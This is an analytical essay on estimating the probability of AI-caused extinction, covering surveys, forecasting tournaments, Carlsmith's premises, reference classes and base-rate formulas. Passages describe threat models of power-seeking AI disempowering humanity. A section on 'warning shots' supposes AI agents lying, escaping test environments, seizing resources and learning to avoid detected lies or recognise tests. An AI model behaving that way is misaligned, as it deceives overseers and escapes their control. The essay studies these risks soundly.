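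A sceptic at 0.12% thinks a yes is 50% likely, and would move to 0.2% after a yes and 0.04% after a no, which averages 0.12%. The gap between the sceptic and the concerned participant, who is at 20%, is now 19.88 points. It would become 21.8 points after a yes and 11.96 after a no. The sceptic therefore expects a gap of 16.88 points, 3 points less than today. The concerned participant, who thinks a yes is 80% likely, expects 19.83, almost no change. On average, each expects only the other's estimate to change. If they agreed on the chance of a yes, both would expect the gap to stay the same on average, however much the answer mattered to them. A single question can therefore be expected to narrow the gap between people only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

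The two groups did agree about several things that public arguments about AI often treat as the main issue. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

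The disagreement is partly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. But the thousand-year question also covered a wider set of outcomes, so some of the apparent agreement may come from sceptics who expect AI to make people miserable without killing them.

### Estimates for slow and rapid progress

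The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

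| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For both 2050 and 2100, the estimate under rapid progress is five times the estimate under slow progress. An expert who accepted both figures for 2050, and gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, would have an overall estimate of 2%. If the expert then saw a new model and decided that rapid progress was three times as likely as before, the overall estimate would rise to 4%, even though the expert's view of how dangerous AI would be in each scenario had not changed.

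The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters had been far less pessimistic than experts about extinction in the 2022 tournament, but they were more pessimistic about a disaster on this scale, so they aren't generally complacent about AI.

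Experts can also disagree about what it means for AI to have "caused" a catastrophe. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Experts who attributed most of the total risk to AI argued that AI will be involved in so much that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed less to it regarded most other dangers as separate. Two people could therefore expect the same war but disagree about whether to count it as caused by AI.

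### When the answer falls by a factor of a million

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Institute surveyed the public about extinction, using two question formats. Some people gave percentages. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which would reduce the AI researchers' 5% to 1 in 20 million.

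An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting personally under its announcement, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had opinions on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still be large. The new format might, for example, lower the experts' estimates by a factor of ten thousand and the superforecasters' by a factor of a thousand.

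The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which one affected the answers. People see percentages in election reports and hear "1 in a million" in talk about lotteries, so the format alone might suggest a range of suitable answers. The list of rare events might also have lowered the answers. One commenter proposed separating the two effects by pairing the "1 in X" format with ordinary events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), and percentages with rare ones, such as death by lightning (0.0003%).

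AI Impacts doesn't think the result undermines its own survey. Somebody who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would put 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which would be strange ways to express a tiny number. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one experiment with this result.

This is a good reply to the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and rounded it up, but it doesn't help much if they had no number in mind. Someone who thinks only that extinction is possible but unlikely has to invent a figure on the spot, and may pick a smallish one from the scale they are given, such as 5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

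People with more practice do use very small percentages. The median was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 0.12% among the sceptics, so asking for a percentage doesn't push everybody up to 1% or more. The experiment's result is a serious problem for polls of the public and a plausible one for the survey of AI researchers. Running the same experiment on experts would show how much the format affects them.

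### Fifty-fifty, and the sum of the parts

An answer of 50% can mean that two outcomes are equally likely or that the speaker has no idea, and a survey at Harvard shows how hard it can be to tell which. In March 2026, Soares spoke there about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, compared with the AI researchers' 5%.

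The audience answered by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer was the middle range, 40–60%, which was labelled "roughly a coin flip". Only 17% of the audience were very or completely confident in their answer, so some of those who chose the middle range may have done so because they were unsure. The lowest range covered everything under 5%, so an estimate of 4% was recorded the same way as one of 0.0001%.

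Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the survey of AI researchers, but added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents who expected governments to step in had to set that expectation aside, which would raise most people's estimates. The two surveys therefore differ in at least four ways: the people asked, the assumption, the answer format and the date. We can't tell from the figures how much of the tenfold difference comes from each.

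Dividing an event into parts can also change the total. Someone who never gives a nonzero probability below 1% might put extinction from any cause at 1%, but when asked separately about AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and everything else, give 1% to each, for a total of 4%. The AI researchers did something like this when their median answer to one of the narrower questions was higher than their median answer to the general one.

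The superforecasters did better. Their medians for extinction were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered diseases, which add up to less than half of their 1% for all causes. (Medians of different questions need not add up exactly, even if every individual is consistent.)

### Does knowing more about AI safety make people more worried?

Experts may disagree because sceptics haven't read the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this explanation by surveying 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Respondents rated how well they knew certain concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements, but did not give probabilities.

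One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. It is central to many arguments that AI could be dangerous. Only 21% of the respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another concept was scalable oversight, which concerns how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

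Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less about safety research, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which means that one can account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's study. They knew the concepts and were much more worried than everybody else, so this small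 group could account for much of the correlation.

Other evidence also suggests that familiarity with the arguments has little effect on people's estimates. The AI researchers who had given the subject little thought had the same 5% median as their colleagues. At Harvard, people who knew a lot about the arguments arrived with much the same estimates as people who knew little. The sceptics who argued for eight weeks had ample opportunity to learn the case for concern, but their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

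Field's survey also shows how much the result depends on which statement people are asked to rate. Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. These views are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But a newspaper could cite the first figure to report that experts are worried, or the second to report that they aren't.

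### People who choose to come

Self-selection explains the Harvard result better than knowledge does. The audience chose to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, which Kestin and Soares cite for comparison, only about 40% agreed with the same statement.

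The event lasted about an hour and raised the median estimate to about 70%. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten who described themselves as experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Two people are too few to show a downward trend among experts, but newcomers clearly moved more than people who had heard the arguments before. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the movement may also have come from social pressure, because people had just heard a speaker argue for a high number. That speaker was Soares, who co-wrote the study.

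Field tried something similar with short texts. Respondents read one of four passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. They had received the survey by email, and reading alone for a few minutes is much less persuasive than spending an evening in a sympathetic crowd. A poll of people who have just chosen to hear one side will tend to produce high estimates.

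### Two starting points

The Forecasting Research Institute removed as much misunderstanding as it could, but the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned participants still differed by a factor of more than 150. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in every field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The Institute traced many of these differences to broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents.

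The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments and wanted to see an AI do something dangerous. One commenter on the Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group needs long arguments because no technology has ever wiped out humanity, so anyone who expects one to do so has to explain why the future will be different. The commenter thought temperament had little to do with it. Another commenter replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, and that an argument that doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough.

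The sceptics' distrust has some basis in arithmetic, but the same arithmetic supports the concerned group if survival, rather than disaster, depends on many conditions. If a disaster requires five independent events, each 80% likely, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a story can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. The first point in the concerned group's own summary of its position was that survival requires many things to go right. According to a commenter, the sceptics' summary of that position left this point out. If survival requires five independent safeguards to work, each with an 80% chance, the probability of survival is about 33% and that of disaster about 67%.

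## What does it mean to say that AI extinction has no reference class?

A life insurer prices a customer's policy by counting deaths among similar customers, and it has to decide who counts as similar. Venn, the logician who defined probability as a proportion, imagined John Smith, a man of thirty who lives in India and has cancer. Suppose that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer do. Smith belongs to all three groups, and the death records don't show which one gives his chance of surviving the year. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

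Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer cases. Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that an insurer who insists on people identical to the customer in every way will find none. Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. In another of Venn's invented examples, living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. A doctor can't tell from these figures whether to recommend the trip to an English patient with tuberculosis, because they are consistent with nearly all such patients dying there or nearly all recovering.

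*A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that people can often draw a reasonable conclusion from two overlapping classes without any data on the overlap. Roth and Tolbert repeat an example in which this is possible, apparently by accident. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so his chance of having paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class. But if he hadn't paid, nine other scouts and two other Canadians would have, which makes eleven people. Alfred must therefore have paid, though real statistics rarely settle a question this way.

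Roth and Tolbert's main argument is that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose two hospital models both fit the past data, but for each of the same thousand patients, one predicts a 10% chance of readmission and the other predicts 30%. If the hospital waits and finds that 290 of them return, the first model was wrong and its designers can correct it. Forecasters who give 10% and 0.1% for AI extinction disagree about a single event, so, as with a single patient, there is almost nothing to count.

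Giving up frequencies doesn't remove the problem either, as the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007. If a probability is a propensity of a physical situation, somebody has to decide which features define the situation. If it measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, somebody has to decide which evidence to include. Followers of Ramsey and de Finetti can avoid these choices by requiring only coherence, but then they can give John Smith any probability they like, and their theory offers no guidance. If they also require probabilities to match known frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies to use.

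### Grexit and superintelligence

If every event has this problem, the problem alone isn't a reason to reject estimates of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they write that AI is an event like no other, but that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". In their view, past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An estimate for car accidents might vary by about 20% depending on which past data is used, which insurers can tolerate. They consider past data a worse guide to political events, and worse still to AI extinction.

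Tetlock is more optimistic about finding reference classes for unusual events. In 2015, it looked as if Greece might leave the euro, which no country had ever done. Tetlock still saw several classes to which "Grexit" could belong: failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, and forced currency conversions. He thinks the same approach can work even for the collapse of the Soviet Union.

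These classes would give different rates, but each contains cases of governments bargaining under pressure, and such bargaining would also decide whether Greece left. People have proposed classes for AI too, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these provides any evidence on whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about. Saying that AI extinction has no reference class is therefore an exaggeration. It has too many, with rates from almost zero (new technologies) to alarmingly high (the arrival of a more intelligent species), and none of them covers those two questions.

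### How a model can replace a class

Scientists can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones because they have a model of how frequency falls as energy rises. To simplify, suppose an impact of a certain energy happens once a year, and every tenfold increase in energy makes impacts ten times rarer. An impact with ten million times the energy would then happen about once in ten million years. Scientists also need to know how much energy would cause a global catastrophe, which they calculate from nuclear test data and the physics of how much dust would darken the sky long enough for agriculture to collapse.

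The resulting probabilities are very small, but specialists take them seriously. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, give the annual chance of an impact that could cause extinction as 1 in 10 million.

Extrapolation alone wouldn't justify such confidence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries the same method on terrorism. Researchers had compiled data on more than 13,000 attacks over about 50 years and found a regular relationship between how many people an attack kills and how often such attacks happen. Extending that trend line to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three powers of ten in deaths, and the extension covers seven more. If the line curves slightly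 downward, the chance could be a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed a great deal during those 50 years, and over seven powers of ten, a change of one in the exponent that sets the slope changes the result ten-million-fold.

The asteroid line is more trustworthy than the terrorism line because large and small asteroids obey the same laws of motion, which will still hold next century, while terrorists' weapons and aims change. A line for AI would be even less trustworthy, since a graph of deaths caused by AI so far would have few points, all from systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

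Even for asteroids, the physics only gives the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. As titotal says, there is no comparable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that scientists can leave human action out of the asteroid estimate and still have a meaningful number, but they can't do this for AI, because people have to build it. Nor can they leave out safety work alone, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them.

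For some dangers, a forecaster can count how often the early steps have happened but has to guess how likely the later ones are. Rowe and Beard describe a 2008 estimate of nuclear risk in which Hellman used the historical frequency of near misses to help estimate the probability of another Cuban missile crisis. For AI extinction, forecasters usually have to rely on judgement at every step.

### Carlsmith's six premises

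The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research and persuasion, and that plan with a good understanding of what they could do with power over people. The first draft, from 2021, split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

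| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways nobody intended | 65% | 14% |
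| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is valid because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, but the individual probabilities are hard to estimate. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to another blogger's five-stage estimate, recounts that Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for getting a low answer by dividing an event into many stages. A cautious person who never gives a stage more than 80% will get at most about 11% for any event divided into ten stages.

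The forecaster Nate Silver made a famous mistake of this kind in 2015. He gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks Silver's most likely error was overlooking how the stages were connected. To see how much that can matter, suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a weak one has a 10% chance. Before the race, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing any particular stage, and multiplying 50% by itself for six stages gives 1.6%. But a candidate who has passed the first stage is probably strong and will probably pass the second. The true chance of passing all six is about 27%, which is half of 0.9⁶ plus a negligible amount for weak candidates.

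Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional, so he avoids the crude form of this error. But to judge his fifth premise, he has to imagine a world where safe AI has proved much harder to build than unsafe AI and people are using unsafe systems anyway. If he instead imagines today's governments and companies, which may be more competent than the ones in that world, his 40% will be too low. He also tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%. This is some evidence that the number of steps didn't produce the result, although someone who already has a total in mind can easily make both versions agree.

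The three-premise version also shows how little the estimate depends on the argument's structure. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% came from the possibility that advanced AI would take longer to arrive than Soares expected. Soares thought 77% was a little low, partly because some catastrophes don't fit the premises. For example, developers might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody had found attractive to use. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced Carlsmith's report, noticed that Carlsmith treated the 5% for his six-premise scenario as roughly the whole risk from power-seeking AI. That is right only if every other route adds almost no risk.

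Leaving out routes to disaster makes an estimate too low, as overcautious numbers do, while leaving out routes to safety makes it too high. Carlsmith thinks a serious incident might lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban, and he notes that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power. Giving such responses too little weight exaggerates the danger in the fourth and fifth premises, but nobody knows whether the error from missing routes to safety is larger than the error from missing routes to disaster.

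The overall estimate is also very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the premises. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the original total. Few people could confidently say that their probability for one of these premises was 40% rather than 46%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%.

### What quiet years can teach

Surviving alongside AI for a few years might seem to be evidence that it is safe. Take two hypotheses, one on which AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity in each decade and one on which the chance is 0.1%, and assume the risk is constant. The probability of getting through five years is √0.9, or 0.949, on the first hypothesis and √0.999, or 0.9995, on the second. Five uneventful years therefore multiply the odds of the first against the second by

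0.949 ÷ 0.9995 ≈ 0.95.

A listener who first thought the two equally likely would now give the more dangerous one a probability of 48.7%. At this rate, its odds would take about 66 years to halve.

This assumes that AI has been equally dangerous all along, and few of the people who are worried about it think so. Hubinger, for one, considered the risk from existing models low. If the danger begins only when systems pass some level of ability that none has reached, both hypotheses give a probability of 1 to everything having gone well so far. The odds are then multiplied by exactly 1, however many years go by. Someone who answers a warning about superintelligence with "we're still here" is reporting something that both sides predicted. (The pessimists can't count it in their favour either.)

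Uneventful years do count against forecasts of great danger soon. If Christiano's 10% estimate for an AI takeover next year is a firm prediction, an uneventful year will multiply the odds of his view against the 0.1% hypothesis by about 0.9. Five uneventful years would multiply the odds of a 30% five-year forecast by 0.7.

Past disasters are also undercounted, because the worst ones would have left nobody to count them. Rowe and Beard mention this bias, which is known as the "anthropic shadow." Similarly, anyone looking back from 2031 will find that humanity survived, whichever hypothesis was true. Philosophers disagree about whether people should therefore ignore their own survival as evidence. If people should ignore it, even the small change from 1 to 0.95 is too large.

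### Does the evidence ever force agreement?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, generalised this point. It calls a probability canonical if people with different reasonable theories would reach about the same figure from the available evidence. The asteroid risk is canonical because routine observations of orbits move everyone towards the same figure. The essay argues that the probability of AI extinction is not canonical, because theories that predict doom and theories that predict safety both fit the history so far, so each person's estimate stays close to the one their theory gave at the start.

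New evidence may even push people further apart. Suppose a new AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws. Someone who thinks like Yudkowsky may conclude that AI's abilities are outrunning human control, and raise their estimate. Someone who sees advanced AI as a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, a comparison the essay takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, may expect the news to wake up regulators, and lower theirs. (The essay makes clear that these reactions are hypothetical. Bostrom's own paper doesn't defend a particular probability, but works through values from 1% to 99%.)

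Both observations are sound and follow from Bayes' theorem alone. But the essay also claims that a thousand years of safe AI would never change anyone's starting opinion, which is false if the risk is constant. The chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, at a risk of 10% per decade, and about 90% at 0.1% per decade, so a thousand safe years would all but rule out the higher figure. The essay's claim holds only if the danger hasn't started yet, or if both theories predict the same thousand safe years for some other reason. Its mathematical appendix defines a class of problems in which the evidence barely favours either side and derives what follows for them, but doesn't prove that AI belongs to that class.

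The rest of the mathematics has a similar gap. The essay represents each theory as a computer program and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. A theory that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so two ideal reasoners who use different languages can start far apart. The essay proves that the length of the program needed to translate between the languages limits their disagreement. But nobody has written Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's view as a programming language, so the limit is unknown and could allow almost any disagreement. The claim that opinions keep shifting without converging depends on how much of the evidence moves the two sides in opposite directions, which the essay doesn't measure either.

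Another argument is that no finite stretch of history can prove that humanity has permanently lost its potential, because it might still recover later. Any test that a computer can finish will therefore misclassify some futures. The argument is correct, and it is a problem for definitions of existential catastrophe that include permanent loss of control. But it doesn't show that the misclassified futures are likely enough to matter to someone who puts the risk at 10%. It also doesn't affect a question with a fixed deadline, such as whether AI will have killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

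### Evidence that both sides would read the same way

The essay's practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on its mathematics, is that the two sides agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether it would raise or lower their estimates. One of its examples is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing resources without human help.

People can agree on whether evidence should raise or lower their estimates without those estimates converging. Everyone could see whether Carlsmith's first two premises, that people can build very capable AI agents and want to use them, had come true. If both did, his original estimate of 5.1% would rise to 9.9%, the product of his probabilities for the other four premises. A sceptic who shared his first two probabilities but started at 0.1% would also nearly double their estimate, to about 0.2%.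 Carlsmith's estimate would still be about fifty times the sceptic's.

The estimates come closer only if the two theories also predict different frequencies for the earlier event. Suppose the illegal acquisition of computing power has a 50% chance of happening each year under the pessimistic theory and a 5% chance under the optimistic one. Three years without a case would multiply the odds of the pessimistic theory by 0.5³ ÷ 0.95³, or about 0.15, while three years without extinction would hardly change them. The theories can be tested before any catastrophe because one of them predicts that a visible event will happen often.

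Pessimists could object that the event might happen without anyone noticing. Carlsmith calls early, containable cases of misbehaviour "warning shots", such as an AI agent lying to people, breaking out of a test environment or taking resources without permission. He thinks they should worry us a great deal, but he also expects more capable systems to be better at predicting what people will detect. Training a system not to lie, for example, might only teach it to avoid lies that get caught. The number of reported incidents could therefore fall, which an optimist would see as progress, even if the systems were no safer.

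Optimists can accept that a warning shot is bad news about current methods and still expect it to prompt a solution, so asking about the methods and the response separately would help. If a developer found that its system was lying and retrained it, outside testers could check whether it still lied in situations that the retraining hadn't covered and where it had no reason to expect a check. Both sides should think worse of the retraining if the lying continued. Finding no lies would give the optimist some support, though a pessimist would first want to know how the testers could be sure that the system hadn't recognised the test.

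## What do base rates suggest, and how much depends on the choice of comparison?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last *n* days. He assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising every day, and that before any observations, every value of that chance is equally likely. His answer, the rule of succession, is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The same formula gave 11/12 for another head after ten heads in a row.

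The rule also applies to things that have never happened. After *n* years without a catastrophe, the chance of getting through the next year is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance of then getting through the year after is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. If you multiply *k* of these fractions together, almost everything cancels and leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next *k* years is therefore

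*k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

There are 74 years from 2026 to 2100. AI research began in 1956, so it has gone 70 years without killing everyone, and the rule gives 74/145, or about 51%. *Homo sapiens* has gone about 300,000 years without dying out, which gives 74/300,075, or about 0.025%.

Neither figure is a credible estimate of the risk from AI. The 51% depends on the assumption that AI research was as dangerous in 1956 as it will be in 2099, and the 0.025% counts Stone Age years as trials, though AI didn't exist then. Both calculations use the same formula, deadline and number of past extinctions (none), so the factor of about 2,000 between them comes entirely from the choice of trials.

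### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to make the choice of comparison more systematic in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He forecast when somebody will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. His method also works for any other event that has not happened yet, including extinction.

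Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, based on 64 years of failure up to 2020. Davidson rejects this because the same rule, used in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. The 91% also depends on the length of a trial. It becomes 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. (The length matters much less after a long record. Counting in months would change the 51% for extinction by less than half a percentage point.)

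Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-year probability. Laplace's rule behaves as if we had already seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Davidson keeps the success and adds imaginary failures until the starting probability is a more sensible 1/*N*. After *n* real failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is then

*k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1),

which is Laplace's rule when *N* is 2.

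To choose *N*, Davidson looked at four reference classes. Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build suggested a first-year probability between 1/3,000 and 1/50, with 1/300 as a conservative estimate. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that the figure should be below 1/130. The third class was notable open conjectures, of which mathematicians solve about one in 170 each year. The fourth class, ten technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, served as a check. Giving each of them a first-year probability above 1/100 would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade.

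Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on 1/300, which gives 4% by 2036. Allowing for growth in researchers and computing power raised this to 8%, and other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%. By design, the method excludes evidence about how capable AI systems already are, which has grown a great deal since 2021.

When the formula is applied to extinction, the result depends heavily on the assumed first-year probability. A probability of 1/300 gives 17% by 2100, and 1/10,000 gives 0.73%. The 70 years without extinction hardly affect the smaller figure, which would still round to 0.73% if they were left out. The method makes the starting assumption explicit, but the forecaster still has to supply it. Davidson could look up how long other inventions took, whereas a forecaster of extinction needs a record of comparable dangers.

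### Six classes and their counts

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* assembles such a record from six reference classes for superhuman AI. Each class yields a chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control, or both. The table gives the average for each class over the first fifty years after such an AI arrives.

| Reference class | Extinction | Share of resources |
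|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0.005% | – |
| Threatening or major inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |

The species class gets the most weight, because many arguments about AI already compare people with the animals that humans displaced. About half the species of very large animals died out after humans arrived, so the simplest count gives 50%. But humans may be exceptional. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven great ape species, so averaging the same extinctions over all eight gives 6.25% per species. Averaging them over roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

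These extinctions took thousands of years, but the forecast covers only fifty. Freitas-Groff therefore measures time in two ways. One is in calendar years, and a new intelligent species drives almost nothing extinct in its first fifty. The other is in computations, by which fifty years of superhuman AI could equal all of human history. Freitas-Groff gives each measure half the weight, and this choice alone halves many of the results.

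Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those about which one could tell a story ending in something like extinction. None of them had killed everyone. The calculation resembles Laplace's, but adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure instead of one of each, so the chance that the next invention kills everyone, after *m* that didn't, is 1/(2*m* + 2). Grouping the inventions into broad categories gives 5%, while counting them one by one gives 0.6%. The 5% figure implies about nine categories, for which Laplace's rule would give 9%.

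Nine harmless categories are weak evidence. If each had carried a 40% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have survived all nine about 1% of the time.

The class of other threats includes asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and bioterrorism, for which researchers have published estimates with some empirical basis. Freitas-Groff gives this class the second-highest weight, reasoning that AI is one more thing that people argue could kill everyone. Its base rate is probably too low for AI, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident and an AI might pursue goals that require killing everyone.

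The remaining classes get much less weight. Governments and companies count as superhuman agents because they combine many minds, and Freitas-Groff measures their power by figures such as US government spending (44% of GDP). For product defects, the estimates run from 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, to about 1 in 5 billion, the chance of dying from contaminated meat. For AI systems so far, Freitas-Groff extrapolated from the deaths recorded in an incident database to an event that kills 8 billion people, much as titotal did with terrorism. None of the curves fitted the data, and Freitas-Groff calls the result uninformative. The survey has no class for conquests or other transfers of power between human groups, which seem at least as relevant as car recalls.

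### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff concludes that reference classes support a probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. For AI taking control of the resources humans now control, the range is 5% to 60%.

The average for extinction is about 4% as an ordinary weighted mean but about 0.03% as a geometric mean, which is pulled down much more by very small entries. For example, the ordinary mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is about 0.1%. The two averages for extinction differ by a factor of more than 100 because many of the survey's entries are tiny.

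The date in the headline is also questionable, because the tables cover the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. If it arrives in 2040, only thirty of those years fall before 2070, and it may not arrive by 2070. The probability of extinction by 2070 should therefore be lower than the figures in the tables.

The figures for control contain at least one error or unexplained discount. The seven estimates of AI's share of the economy after fifty years are all above 50%, but the survey gives their weighted mean as 30.5%, and a mean can't be lower than every number it averages. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and invites readers to change the weights.

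The 5% to 60% range is mostly an expected share of resources, so 20% doesn't mean a one-in-five chance that AI takes over. AI control also doesn't have to be a disaster, since people might remain in charge of the systems that run their economy. Freitas-Groff expects the probability of an existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between the range for extinction and the range for control. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the counts where between them it falls.

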